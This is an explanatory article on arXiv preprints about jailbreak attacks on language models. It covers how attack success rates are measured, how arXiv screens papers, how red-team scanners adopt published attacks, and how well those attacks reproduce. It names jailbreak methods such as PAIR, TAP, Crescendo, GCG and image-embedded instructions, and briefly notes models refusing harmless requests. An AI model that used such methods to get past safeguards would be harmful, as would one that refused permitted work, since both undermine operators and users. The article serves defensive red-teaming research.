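# arXiv preprints on jailbreak attacks: how red-teamers use them and how reliable they are

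## What is an attack preprint, and who checks it before it appears?

arXiv is a free online repository where researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and neighbouring fields post their papers, usually before a journal or conference has reviewed them. It held nearly 3 million manuscripts in January 2026, according to Library Learning Space (2026). A paper that its authors make public before peer review, or without it, is a preprint. In peer review, a journal or conference sends the paper to other specialists, who read it, criticise it and advise on whether to accept it.

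Some computer science papers on arXiv describe attacks on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, like those for help making a weapon. A jailbreak is an input, or a method of producing inputs, that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. An attack preprint presents a new jailbreak and reports how often it worked.

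Red-teamers test a system by attacking it, with the owner's permission, to find its failures. If academics broke one company's model last month, a red-teamer at another company will want to know whether the same method breaks theirs, and they can learn the method from a preprint months before it appears at a conference. At that point, the authors may well be the only people who have checked the results.

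### An invented example

Suppose a supermarket offers a recipe assistant and trains it to refuse every request for a dessert. Two researchers think they have found a way to reword requests so that the assistant answers them. They write 50 dessert requests, reword each one this way and send them to the assistant. They then have a second language model label each of the 50 responses as a success or a failure. It labels 45 as successes, and the researchers report an attack success rate of 90%.

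The rewording method is the jailbreak. The recipe assistant is the target model, the model on which the researchers test the attack; many papers say "victim model". The second language model is the judge. A judge can also be a person, a list of words to look for, or a classifier, which is a program trained to sort texts into classes. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of test requests for which the judge finds that the attack succeeded:

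ASR = judged successes / test requests = 45 / 50 = 90%

Both numbers in the fraction depend on choices the researchers made. The 45 is the number of responses labeled successful, and nobody has tested the recipes by baking them. If the judge passes every response that lacks an apology, a recipe for potato soup counts as a successful dessert. The 50 is the length of the researchers' own list. Each response is therefore worth two percentage points, and changing three labels in the same direction would move the rate from 90% to 84% or 96%.

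The rate also means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can access, and what resources the attacker has. In the example, the attacker wants a dessert recipe, knows nothing about the inside of the assistant, has the same chat window as any customer and sends one message per recipe. Security researchers call this a black-box attack. Another team might also reach 90%, but with a full copy of the model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and a day of computing for each request. That is a white-box attack, and the supermarket has much less reason to fear it from customers as long as it keeps the weights private.

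### The usual parts of an attack paper

Real attack papers mostly follow the plan of the dessert experiment on a larger scale. The authors first describe the method, which may be a fixed way of framing a request, a search procedure that alters the input step by step until the model complies, or a second language model that writes attempts and revises them after each refusal. They then name the test requests, which they wrote themselves or took from a public list, and the target models, which often include both downloadable models and commercial ones they can only query over the internet. A careful paper gives the exact model version and settings, because companies update their products without changing the name.

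The paper then describes the judge and reports the headline rate, which is usually high and usually appears in the abstract. In 2024, *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* observed that most jailbreak papers claim great effectiveness, "often boasting near-100% attack success rates". A table normally compares the new attack with earlier ones. The authors have often rerun the earlier attacks themselves, which is slightly awkward because they choose the settings for their own competitors. Some papers link to working code, while others promise it for later or withhold it because it would help malicious users as much as it would help testers.

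Attack papers have no common standard for these parts. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues describe a system that turns attack papers into runnable code. They ran 30 published attacks on the same 10 target models, with the same requests (AdvBench, a widely used public list of harmful requests) and the same judge (OpenAI's model GPT-4o). According to the paper's lay summary, many of the original papers use different datasets, model settings and scoring rules, so it is hard to know whether their results can be compared. A reader who finds a 90% success rate in one abstract and 75% in another therefore cannot yet tell which attack is stronger.

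### What arXiv checks before posting

A new author goes through two checks. The first is endorsement. Before someone's first paper in a subject area, an established arXiv author in that area must vouch for them. arXiv asks endorsers to know the person or see the paper, and to check that the paper suits the subject. It tells them that endorsement is not peer review, and it does not expect them to read the paper in detail or verify that the work is correct. Endorsement happens once per area, so an author endorsed years ago for a paper on password managers needs no new endorsement for a jailbreak paper in the same area.

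The second filter is moderation, which every submission goes through. According to arXiv's page *Volunteer Moderators*, hundreds of unpaid subject experts make "quick checks" on whether a submission is in the right subject area and is likely to interest professional researchers. A paper goes up by default, and the moderator acts only if something seems wrong with the classification or with the scholarly nature of the content. arXiv says that moderators "are not referees" and that a typical day may mean screening 10 papers in about 10 minutes.

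That leaves about a minute per paper. In that time an expert can see that the dessert paper is security research and not an advertisement, that it has references and a results table, and that it does not belong under linguistics, but not whether the 45 responses contained desserts. arXiv reserves the right to decline papers with plagiarised or falsified content, but a moderator would have to spot the falsification from the text alone, and an honest mistake in the judge's instructions would be even harder to spot.

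Safety seems to play little part in the screening either. arXiv's list of example reasons for declining a paper, which it calls incomplete, covers originality, tone, offensive images, duplicate submissions and rights to the material. It does not mention the risk that a reader might misuse what a paper describes. This suggests that authors mainly decide for themselves how much of a working attack to print.

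### Where attack papers appear, and how many there are

arXiv has no category for jailbreaks. Its overview page, *Computer Science*, describes cs.CR (Cryptography and Security) as covering all areas of cryptography and security, with authentication and public-key cryptosystems among the examples. cs.AI (Artificial Intelligence) covers all areas of AI except for a handful with categories of their own, and the exceptions include machine learning (cs.LG) and the processing of human language (cs.CL). An attack on a language model fits the wording of cs.CR, cs.CL and cs.LG at least as well as that of cs.AI, which leaves the choice largely to the authors. They can also cross-list a paper, so that it shows up in further categories. *LLM-Virus*, a jailbreak paper from the first days of 2025, has cs.CR as its main category and cross-lists to cs.AI and cs.CL. A red-teamer who follows a single category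 will miss some papers.

No count of jailbreak preprints alone has turned up, so the nearest substitute is the size of arXiv's whole cs.CR category. The *Cryptography and Security* listings show 328 entries for January 2023 and 657 for January 2026, twice as many. I compare the same month because the numbers vary within a year; May 2023 has 463 entries. September 2025 has 740, and the whole of 2025 has 7,924, or about 660 a month. These totals appear to include papers cross-listed from other categories.

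It is unclear how much of the growth comes from jailbreak papers. Of the first 50 titles of 2025, two contain the word "jailbreak" (*LLM-Virus* and *Auto-RT*), and others are for papers on Wi-Fi, ransomware, blockchains and anti-counterfeiting tags. Fifty titles are far too few for an estimate. The totals do show that the number of new security papers, which volunteers screen and a red-teamer might want to follow, has roughly doubled in three years.

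### Versions and withdrawals

Authors can change an arXiv paper after it appears, but they must create a new, dated version, and all earlier versions stay public, according to arXiv's *To replace an article*. The only exceptions are publication details, such as a journal reference, which authors may add at any time without creating a new version. arXiv also asks authors to describe their changes in a comments field. Some give useful detail, as Liu and colleagues did for *How Breakable Is Privacy*, a 2025 paper on privacy attacks, when they noted that "the experimental data have been corrected". Others write nothing, although arXiv warns that readers will then generally assume the worst.

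The success rate reported in an attack paper can change between versions, so two red-teamers can correctly quote different rates from the same paper if they read different versions. arXiv's daily email alerts leave out revisions after the fifth version, so readers who rely on them can miss later changes.

*Withdrawing an article* explains that a paper can't be completely removed once arXiv has announced it. To withdraw it, the authors can add a new version that is marked as withdrawn, gives their reason and has no link to the full text. The earlier versions, including their full text, remain easy to open. For example, *NET-SA*, a paper on secure data aggregation, is still in the 2025 listing, with its author's explanation that they lacked a supervisor's authorisation to submit it.

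The permanent record lets readers trace a corrected number, but it is a problem for authors who later decide they published too much. If a team regrets putting working prompts in an appendix, it can post a version without them, but the original stays public. arXiv considers requests for removal only if the submitter had no legal right to agree to the licence.

### What arXiv changed in 2025 and 2026

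arXiv has tightened its rules several times since the autumn of 2025, largely because of text written by language models. On 31 October 2025 it announced, in *Attention Authors* (2025), that its computer science section would consider review articles (surveys of existing work) and position papers (arguments for a view) only after a journal or conference had accepted them and they had passed peer review. The HKUST Library quotes arXiv's reason: language models had made papers fast and easy to write, especially papers without new results, and the flood was worst in computer science. The Decoder adds that arXiv found many of the submitted reviews to be little more than annotated bibliographies. arXiv also pointed out that the rule was technically not new. It had never officially accepted the two types, and moderators had let them in at their discretion.

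The rule affects jailbreak papers unevenly. A paper reporting a new attack with a 90% success rate counts as ordinary research and can appear once a moderator approves it, while a survey comparing fifty such attacks, or an essay arguing that the field measures success badly, must now wait for peer review. The rule is understandable, but it holds back some of the papers that would help readers put the new attack in perspective.

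arXiv then announced on its *latest news* page that from 21 January 2026 it would no longer accept institutional email addresses for endorsement. Until then, a university address had been enough for a first-time submitter, as Library Learning Space reports. Now every newcomer needs the endorsement of an established author in the same field. The astronomer Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, described the change as an attempt to stem fraudulent submissions. On 11 February, arXiv also began to require an English version of every paper, partly to help its moderators. According to Physics Today (2026), the blog post announcing this rule drew more than 45 opposing comments within several weeks, which arXiv's administrators called a record.

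By May 2026 arXiv had added a one-year ban for authors if it finds "incontrovertible evidence" that they submitted unchecked machine-written content. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that specialists in research integrity welcomed the rule but doubted whether anyone could enforce it at arXiv's scale. CERN Courier (2026) gives examples of such evidence, including references to papers that do not exist and a leftover note from the language model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. Such a note would discredit an attack paper, because the success rate is its main result. But the rule would not catch an invented rate without a note, or a rate measured honestly with a poor judge.

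arXiv also limits each author to two new submissions per calendar month, and on 1 July 2026 it left Cornell University, its home for 25 years, to become an independent nonprofit. Taken together, the new rules restrict who may submit, how often, and with what kind of text. None of them has anyone look at whether an experiment supports its headline number.

### From posting to peer review

For preprints that go on to a conference, the delay before publication there can be short or long. Its start is easy to date because arXiv assigns each paper an identifier in the month it first announces the paper and cannot back-date that identifier (*Availability of submissions*).

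*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* introduces a benchmark (a fixed set of test requests with a scoring method) and argues that earlier scoring overstated how well jailbreaks work. It was posted to arXiv in February 2024, revised that August, and presented in December at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. OpenAI released GPT-4o during those ten months. The time from posting to presentation was five months for *Jailbreak Foundry*, which reruns 30 published attacks. Fang and colleagues posted it in February 2026 and presented it that July at ICML, another leading machine learning conference.

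So a red-teamer who waited for peer review would have started five months late in one case and ten in the other. Neither paper is quite typical, because both test other people's attacks instead of proposing a new one, and both got into leading conferences. A preprint that three conferences have rejected looks the same on arXiv as one not yet submitted anywhere. Even when a conference accepts a paper, its reviewers have read it and questioned its design but have seldom rerun the experiments.

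The quickest sign of review is a note in the comments field or journal reference, where authors can record that a venue has accepted the paper. Eight of the first 50 entries in the 2025 listing for cs.CR name a conference, workshop or journal, but neither of the two jailbreak papers in those 50 does. That may mean that no venue had accepted them, or only that nobody had updated the entries.

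## How does a preprint become a test that red-teamers run?

Researchers who publish an attack write code for their own experiments, but a red-teamer needs a version that runs against a different model, often more than once. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) wrote in *garak* that teams testing language models had to rely on researchers to publish code or implement the findings themselves, whereas testers of image systems already had a shared library. Even published code often needed heavy changes before it would run on other models.

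"garak: A Framework for Security Probing Large Language Models" presents garak, a free scanner, which is a program that sends a model or product many prepared attacks, evaluates the responses and produces a report. In garak, each attack is a separate module called a probe. Promptfoo, Giskard and Microsoft's PyRIT do similar work, and all four tools include attacks from the research literature.

Suppose the dessert paper is posted on arXiv with the 90% success rate, and a second supermarket wants to know whether the rewording also works on its own recipe assistant.

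### Choosing the paper

The first step is to choose a paper from the hundreds that appear each month. Promptfoo, which makes the scanner of the same name, keeps a public database for this purpose. According to Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*, the database covered over 400 papers at the time of writing, while the scanner included "dozens of approaches from the literature", so most of the papers had probably not become scanner modules. The company says it selects for effectiveness and efficiency in real use, but it does not publish the comparisons behind its choices.

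Promptfoo's *Language Model Security Database* had 985 entries on 9 September 2026, up from 959 on 21 July, which is about one new entry every two days. Some recent entries cover problems other than jailbreaks, such as models that refuse harmless requests and software that fails to hide personal data in scanned documents. A person reviews and approves a summary of each new paper before it is listed, but this review does not verify the paper's success rate. Promptfoo warns that measurements are "research-reported unless independent verification is stated".

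One entry in the July copy is the unqualified claim that language models are vulnerable to an attack that hides a harmful request in the summary of an academic paper. A reader who sees only the entry could take this for a confirmed weakness of language models in general, when it may be one team's result on a few of them.

garak's maintainers publish their criteria. Under the rules in garak's *Writing a Probe*, a new probe should differ from the existing ones, contain a reasonable number of prompts (about 30 is the minimum) and have a research article or experiments showing that it works. The maintainers are selective because every probe takes up their time, and also costs users time and money whenever they run it.

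The dessert paper would probably pass because it is a research article, it has 50 requests, and nobody has submitted a similar rewording. The rules require evidence that the attack unlocked "something somewhere", but they don't require peer review or independent replication. That threshold is sensible for a tool meant to explore weaknesses, but a paper can meet it with one real success on one model, even if its headline success rate is badly wrong.

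The choice of attack also depends on the target model. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, which describes the work of Microsoft's AI red team, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) point out that a small model may not understand text in an unusual encoding, so encoding attacks on it are probably a waste of effort. They may work on a larger model that can read the encoded text.

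### Turning the method into code

In garak, the programmer who adds the dessert attack writes a probe that either contains the reworded requests or produces them from a template. A second component, the generator, sends them to the target and collects the responses. A third, the detector, is the judge. Users can also add "buffs", which alter the prompts before they reach the target, for example by paraphrasing them.

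The programmer then fills in a description of the probe, including its goal, its default detector and a link to its source. In garak, the link should go to an academic paper if there is one, otherwise to a blog post, and to a social media post only as a last resort. The programmer may also copy the paper's abstract into the documentation. This shows users where the probe comes from, but it can also put an unchecked claim, such as a 90% success rate, into the manual of a security tool.

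Before submitting the code, the programmer checks that it loads, appears in the list of probes and passes the automated tests. The guide also suggests a trial scan of Llama 2, an older Meta model that it calls "notoriously tricky" to get to misbehave. None of these steps compares the probe's success rate with the one in the paper. The programmer can also choose any suitable detector in place of the paper's judge, so the probe might use the paper's prompts but count successes in a completely different way.

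Some attacks lose more when a programmer converts them into tests. If a paper describes a search that builds a new input for each target, the programmer can either include the search or store inputs from an earlier one. Stored inputs take much less computation to run. garak offers both options for the search methods GCG and AutoDAN. Derczynski and colleagues warn that well-protected models may detect some or all of the stored prompts. Even if every stored prompt fails, a fresh search might still succeed.

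PyRIT, Microsoft's toolkit, breaks attacks into reusable parts. Testers can combine lists of harmful requests, converters that change the wording or encoding, attack strategies and scorers (PyRIT's term for judges). Bullwinkel and colleagues name three of the strategies: PAIR, TAP and Crescendo. PAIR and TAP use a second language model to write and revise attempts, and TAP explores several branches at once. Crescendo spreads the attack over a conversation. A programmer adding a similar method can reuse much of this code.

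Converting a paper into a test is becoming faster. *Jailbreak Foundry*, the system that reran 30 published attacks, takes about 28 minutes per paper. AutoRedTeamer, a research system from 2025, uses language models to read papers and add attacks to its collection, so an attack can go from arXiv into a test without a person reading the paper. Its developers report higher success rates at lower cost, although Promptfoo cautions that such figures depend on choices in the automation, such as how the system searches and what it stores between attempts.

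### From a scan to a decision

The template for new garak probes leaves them out of default scans unless the programmer switches them on, so someone at the second supermarket may have to select the dessert probe by name.

Suppose they do. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, an introduction to the tool from 2024, garak by default collects ten responses to each prompt. With 50 prompts, that makes 500 responses. If the detector marks 60 of them as failures, the failure rate is

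60 / 500 = 12%

The report gives this rate, and a separate "hit log" lists the prompts and responses the detector marked, so that a person can read them. garak can also group the results under standard headings, such as the security organisation OWASP's ten main risks for language-model applications, and it lists the most successful attacks first.

The scan used a different target from the paper's, ten responses per request instead of one, and perhaps another judge, so the gap between its 12% and the paper's 90% doesn't show that the second assistant is much safer than the first. Derczynski and colleagues say it would be "pointless" to treat garak's results as a benchmark, because users configure each run differently. They want a scan to give decision-makers a broad idea of where a system fails. They also argue that an output is a failure only if it violates a policy. If the second supermarket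 doesn't object to its assistant giving out dessert recipes, the 60 it gave are not a security problem.

At Microsoft, the red team identifies risks and the product teams develop the fixes. Microsoft tested its Phi-3 language models in what Bullwinkel and colleagues call break-fix cycles, several rounds of attacking the models and fixing the weaknesses found. The red team relies on human experts to assess responses in specialised fields such as medicine, where it considers language models less reliable as judges.

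Promptfoo can run its checks automatically when programmers change an application, so a published attack may delay a release even if nobody on the team has heard of the paper. The project's page lists OpenAI and Anthropic as users, though this does not show which attacks they ran on which models.

Outsiders often have trouble finding out how red-teamers turn a preprint into a test. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reviewed 228 works on red-teaming, 38 on manual exercises and 190 on automated methods. Some released their full prompts, some withheld them to prevent misuse, and others mentioned red-teaming without describing the instructions. The review left out fixed jailbreak templates, so it offers little evidence of how often testers disclose those. Still, when a company reports only that it "red-teamed" a model, readers can't tell whether it tried recent attacks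 from arXiv.

### Who makes the scanners, and what they cite

The owners of all four tools have something to gain. NVIDIA employs several of garak's developers and sells the chips on which many language models run, so it benefits if companies feel safe using those models. Microsoft, which describes PyRIT as the joint work of its red team and outside contributors, sells many of the products that team tests. Giskard sells testing software for AI agents (models that can take actions on a user's behalf), so it benefits from a long list of attacks.

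Promptfoo's position has changed the most. On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was acquiring the company and would build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses that use AI agents. By April, Promptfoo described itself as part of OpenAI. OpenAI therefore owns a tool that people use to test its models and its competitors' models, as well as a database of those models' weaknesses. This gives OpenAI a reason to treat attacks on its own models more gently. Promptfoo has promised to keep maintaining the open-source version, and the licence lets others copy the code and continue developing it without OpenAI.

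Promptfoo had a commercial interest before the sale, too, because it sells an alternative to the measurements it criticizes. Its article on success rates argues that the numbers in papers are hard to compare, which may well be right, but then recommends the company's own judges and calls two of the company's attack strategies among its most efficient.

The tools differ in how clearly they credit their sources. garak has a field for the source of each probe, and the 2024 paper names the work behind many of them. Microsoft's *Bibliography* for PyRIT has more than 80 entries. Of the first 15 alphabetically, 11 link to arXiv, and the other four are a security firm's blog post, a research page from Anthropic, a Microsoft report and a proposed standard. The bibliography covers everything the documentation mentions, including a well-known paper on training neural networks, so a paper can be listed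 even if PyRIT contains no attack from it.

In Giskard's documentation, *Prompt Injection (OWASP LLM 01)* lists 13 probes, of which three link to arXiv, one links to a security firm's blog and nine have no link. Prompt injection means inserting instructions that override those of a model's operator, but the list also includes ordinary jailbreaks. One of the nine entries without a link describes its technique as having "significantly higher success rates than standard injection methods", but gives no figure or source that a buyer could check.

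TAP appears in both PyRIT and Giskard. A company that uses these two scanners may be testing the same published attack twice, in which case two good results would be weaker evidence than they seem.

### What red-teamers say they use

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) reports interviews from December 2022 and January 2023 with 28 people who attacked language models. They included researchers, software engineers, an artist and someone who did inventory at a weed farm, and some worked on professional red teams. They found ideas on Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack, including an invitation-only Slack group for professionals. One professional had used a methodical academic framework on earlier AI systems, but for language models the team started over and copied "what literally every Twitter user has been doing".

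This is good evidence that forums mattered, but it does not show how much they matter now. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only weeks before the first interviews, so there were few jailbreak papers. The researchers also first contacted the people most active in online discussions, who were likely to call those discussions important. The garak paper names the online community as the main source of knowledge, but it cites these interviews and shares two authors with the interview study, so it should not count as independent evidence.

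Microsoft's later account supports this. By October 2024 the company's red team had run over 80 operations on more than 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based methods, and sometimes better. Gradient-based methods use a model's internal numbers to calculate which changes to the input will bring the model closer to complying. They take a lot of computing and are usually white-box attacks, so testers cannot run them directly on most commercial products. Bullwinkel and colleagues also report that handmade jailbreaks circulate on forums much more widely than the strings of odd characters that gradient-based methods produce.

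In one operation, the team tested a model that accepts text and images. The model usually refused harmful requests in text but often complied when the instructions appeared in an image. In another, the team found an outdated video component that could have given an attacker access to internal systems, a weakness no jailbreak paper would have revealed. The paper supports its general claim with case studies and experience but does not give success rates for the two kinds of method on the same products, so readers have to trust the team's judgment about what "often" means.

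Red-teamers still have reason to read arXiv. The strategies that Microsoft's team built into PyRIT include PAIR and TAP, which both come from preprints and don't need gradients. They automate what people on forums do by hand when they try a wording, read the refusal and try again. The team's experience is therefore mainly an argument against gradient-based attacks, which take a lot of compute and which academics have studied a great deal.

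The 2024 paper on garak credits preprints for several of its jailbreak probes, but cites a social media post for a probe that uses invisible characters and a blog post for one that tries to extract private conversations. Test requests also come from various sources. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners who build or reuse collections of adversarial prompts. Some wrote new collections, some adapted existing ones, and some drew on people's conversations with models. Some were also motivated by jailbreaks they had seen in public use.

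A jailbreak can also get into a scanner through a bounty programme, without ever appearing on arXiv. These programmes pay outsiders who report flaws privately, so the outsiders have a reason to find attacks that work but not to write papers about them. 0DIN, a bounty programme for AI models run by Mozilla, turns jailbreaks it has received into packs of probes, which 0DIN's *Probes* describes as extensions for open-source tools such as garak.

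A tester who wants to break one product this week would probably do better to start with forums, bounty reports and hand testing. A forum post often contains a prompt that recently worked on a product people use, but seldom includes how many times the prompt failed. Papers are more useful for building repeatable tests because they normally describe the method, list the target models and report a success rate over a set of requests, which others can check even if it was measured poorly.

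### What speed gains, and what it costs

Attacks can move quickly from arXiv into a scanner, which gives defenders an early warning. The second supermarket could test the dessert attack within days, instead of waiting months for peer review. If it works, the supermarket can start on a fix while customers are still discovering the attack.

Scanners also test far more than a person could. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the number of products and the range of risks had made fully manual testing impractical, and that repeated automated tests help estimate how likely a failure is. With a scanner, a small company without AI specialists can run attacks that its staff could not have programmed.

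However, everyone who uses the module inherits the paper's mistakes, and an overstated success rate can make a target look safer than it is. Suppose 40 of the 45 "desserts" in the original paper were really potato soups, so the true success rate was 5 out of 50, or 10%. The second supermarket runs the probe with a better judge, gets 12%, and concludes that its assistant mostly withstands an attack that worked on a competitor's assistant 90% of the time. In fact the attack rarely worked on either assistant, so the supermarket has learned very little about how its own would handle an effective one.

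A poor judge in the scanner causes the opposite problem. If the judge also counts soups as successful attacks, the report wrongly shows a serious weakness, and the staff may spend a week repairing an assistant that was following its rules.

Weak attacks are expensive, too. With garak's minimum of about 30 prompts and ten responses to each, 100 probes produce

100 × 30 × 10 = 30,000 responses

The user has to pay for every response to the probes, and a person should read at least some of the responses. If 50 of 100 probes never worked outside the experiments in their source papers, they use half the budget and add 50 failed attacks to the report, which make the model look safe.

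Even a good attack becomes less useful as a test once every scanner includes it. Derczynski and colleagues note that defenders try to score well against known weaknesses without worrying whether the protection extends to new ones. A developer could train the recipe assistant to refuse the 50 reworded requests from the paper, and the next scan would show 0% attack success even if a slightly different rewording still produced a cake recipe.

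Promptfoo says that when its programmers implement published methods, they "regularly" find that they cannot reproduce the reported success rate without reconstructing details that most papers leave out. If they guess a detail wrong, the module may fail even though the attack in the paper works. If the authors later correct their rate on arXiv, the scanner keeps running the old code until someone notices and changes it.

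## Do published attacks work when someone else runs them?

Promptfoo's programmers regularly fail to match the success rate reported in a paper, but that alone doesn't show who is at fault. They may have guessed a detail wrong, the target model's developer may have changed the model, or the researchers may have counted successes too generously. People also use "reproducing" for three different checks.

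Suppose the second supermarket wants to check the 90% in the dessert paper. It could do a rerun, using the researchers' code on the same recipe assistant with the same 50 requests, to see whether the judge again counts 45 successes. It could do a reimplementation, writing new code from the paper's description, which also tests whether the paper explains the method well enough for others to use. Or someone on the staff could read the 45 responses counted as successes to see whether they contain desserts, which checks what the 90% means.

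If 40 of the 45 responses are potato soups and the supermarket uses the researchers' judge, a rerun and a reimplementation can both give a success rate of exactly 90%, even though the attack rarely produces a dessert.

### Rerunning an attack

Rerunning a published attack is usually the easiest way to check it if the model can be downloaded. JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, stores the prompts from several attacks so that anyone can try them again. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that running a model on one's own machines usually adds negligible randomness, and that querying it through a hosting service changes the success rate by at most 1 to 3 percentage points. Judging whether an attack succeeded is less stable, because GPT-4 can give different verdicts on the same response even when testers fix the seed, a setting that should make random choices repeatable.

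Commercial models are harder to retest because their owners keep changing them. After JailbreakBench released its stored prompts, the success rate of the prompts from the search method GCG on OpenAI's GPT models fell to about 5% by June 2024, probably because of safety patches. This drop isn't evidence against the original measurement, because the later tests ran on changed models, but it does mean that the attack is no longer much use.

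Nobody seems to have rerun the original code of a large number of jailbreak papers and published the results, so it is unclear how often a rerun would reproduce the reported number. Most of the evidence comes from reimplementations.

### Reimplementing 30 attacks

With its 30 attacks, *Jailbreak Foundry* appears to be the largest test of this kind. It divides the work among three language models:

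- The planner (Gemini 3 Pro) reads the whole paper, and the researchers' code if they released any, and writes a detailed plan with the steps, prompts and default settings.
- The coder (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) turns the plan into a program and tests it until it runs.
- The auditor (GPT-5.1 Codex) compares the program with the plan line by line and sends back a list of mistakes. It never runs the program.

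The coder and the auditor repeat their steps until the auditor finds no deviation or they reach a set limit. The system then runs the finished attack, using the paper's own target model, test requests, settings and judge as far as possible. When a paper reports several results, Fang and colleagues compare only one, normally the one for the most recent GPT model in the main table. The 30 attacks come from 26 papers, four of which supplied two variants each. The system had usable code from the original researchers for 22 attacks and only the text of the paper for the other eight.

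The new success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones, but individual results ranged from 16 points lower to 20 points higher.

The average is close to zero partly because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. If one reimplementation scores 20 points too high and another scores 20 points too low, their average gap is zero even though neither has reproduced its paper. The mean absolute gap, which ignores direction, is more informative. Fang and colleagues give it as 5.7 points, but three of their printed differences don't match the rates beside them. For the TrojFill attack, for example, the printed difference is 6.3 points, but the rates are 97.0% and 87.5%, which differ by 9.5. Recalculating from the rates gives a mean absolute gap of 5.9 points and leaves the average gap at +0.26.

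On a list of 50 requests, 5.9 points is about three responses. Eighteen of the 30 attacks came within five points of the published rate, and six missed it by more than ten. This agreement is good, and better than Promptfoo's experience would suggest. Because a separate team working from the papers got similar numbers, it is unlikely that many of these researchers invented their results or reported one extremely lucky run.

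The 15 attacks with a published rate of 90% or more lost 3.2 points on average when reimplemented, while the other 15 gained 3.7, a difference that the overall average hides. Some of this is unavoidable, because a rate of 98% can rise by at most 2 points. A red-teamer who reads that an attack works 95% of the time should expect a slightly lower rate, even if the paper is sound and the reimplementation is careful.

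### Why the agreement looks better than it is

Fang and colleagues accepted only papers that report results on the public requests in AdvBench or JailbreakBench, and they excluded white-box attacks such as GCG. A paper's results would be much harder to match if its researchers wrote their own requests and never released them, and Promptfoo's programmers may well have had such papers in mind.

The system also tried to correct low results but not high ones. When a reimplementation's success rate fell more than ten points short of the paper's, a second coding agent, Claude Code, looked for the cause and changed the program. Six attacks received this extra repair. Their average gap had been −16.2 points, and five of them improved. Four attacks exceeded the published rate by more than ten points, but none was repaired for that reason. The system kept a repaired program whenever its success rate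 was at least as high as before, even if the new rate was further from the paper's.

The procedure could therefore raise the average but never lower it. The gaps for the 24 attacks without a repair add up to +42.1 points, so the mean deviation before the repairs would have been about

(42.1 − 6 × 16.2) / 30 = −1.8 points

There is a reasonable argument for repairing the new program only when its success rate falls short of the published one, since a low rate often comes from a bug, and such a bug isn't evidence about the original attack. But a high rate can come from a change to the method. The largest gain was for SATA-MLM, an attack that hides key words and has the model fill them in. Its published success rate was 68%, and the new program reached 88%. Fang and colleagues attribute the increase partly to stronger retries and a more consistent focus on the main hidden word. That sounds like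 an improved version of the attack, so the 88% doesn't really confirm the 68%.

The same preference for high rates affects another experiment by Fang and colleagues. They rebuilt three attacks with altered versions of the system, each time either replacing one of its three language models with Kimi K2.5 or removing the planner or the auditor. One attack was ReNeLLM, which rewords a request and places it in a new context. The full system reached 72.4% on it, and the five altered systems reached between 54% and 66%. The published rate is 58.9%, so all five altered systems came closer to it than the full system did, but Fang and colleagues treat their lower rates as a loss of quality.

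Besides comparing the rates, they checked the new programs for four attacks by hand against the original code, using eight criteria such as the order of the steps, the prompts and the stopping rule. All four passed, with scores between 12 and 16 out of 16. For the past-tense attack, which rewrites a request as a question about the past, they ran the old and new programs on three requests, and both succeeded on the same two. These checks are encouraging, but they cover only a few of the attacks. For the rest, readers have to rely mainly on the auditor, which compares the program with the plan. If the plan misdescribes the attack, the auditor may approve a program that repeats the mistake.

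The main limitation is that the attacks were scored with each paper's own judge. This is the right way to test whether a number is repeatable, because a new judge would change what counts as a success, but it also repeats the old judge's mistakes, such as counting failed attacks as successes. For three attacks, however, GPT-4o replaced the original human judges, so the definition of success may have changed. The 5.9-point gap is good evidence that other people can get roughly the same numbers, but almost no evidence about how many responses would help a criminal.

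### What the researchers' code adds

Many papers leave out important details, so released code should make reproduction easier. To measure this, Fang and colleagues reimplemented five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper and the code. In the second case, their agents read the original code but did not run it.

The mean success rate was 66.5% using the papers' text alone and 86.3% with the code, compared with the average of 77.0% reported in the papers. The table gives the individual results. Each text-only rate is the rate with code minus the reported gain.

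| Attack | Published rate | From the text alone | With the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| EquaCode | 87.1% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| ABJ | 82.1% | 81.8% | 87.0% |
| SATA-ELP | 48.0% | 54.3% | 64.4% |
| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 53.2% | 88.0% |
| GTA | 100.0% | 51.4% | 100.0% |

(These columns average 66.3% and 87.1%, a gain of 20.8 points instead of the printed 19.8, but the pattern is the same.)

Having the code made the biggest difference for GTA, which builds a game-theory scenario over several turns of conversation. The new version of GTA has 1,385 lines of code, while EquaCode, which turns the request into an equation and a coding task, has 118. A few paragraphs can't describe a long program as completely as they can a fixed template. According to Fang and colleagues, the code mostly supplied defaults and small details missing from the papers, such as longer role descriptions and strict output formats,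 rather than new ideas.

However, using the code raised the success rates without consistently bringing them closer to the published ones. For four of the five attacks, the version built from the paper's text alone was closer, and only GTA clearly needed the code to match. This is partly because Fang and colleagues deliberately included the attacks with the largest gains in their main experiment, but the full set of 30 looks similar. The eight attacks without code averaged 4.5 points below the published rates, and the 22 with code averaged 2.0 points above them. Ignoring direction, the average gap was 5.2 points without code and 6.2 with it.

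The two groups contain different attacks, so comparing them doesn't show that code is useless for reproduction. It does suggest that whether an attack works better with the code is a separate question from whether the code confirms the paper's results, and that there is stronger evidence for the first. A red-teamer who wants a strong test should still get the code if it exists.

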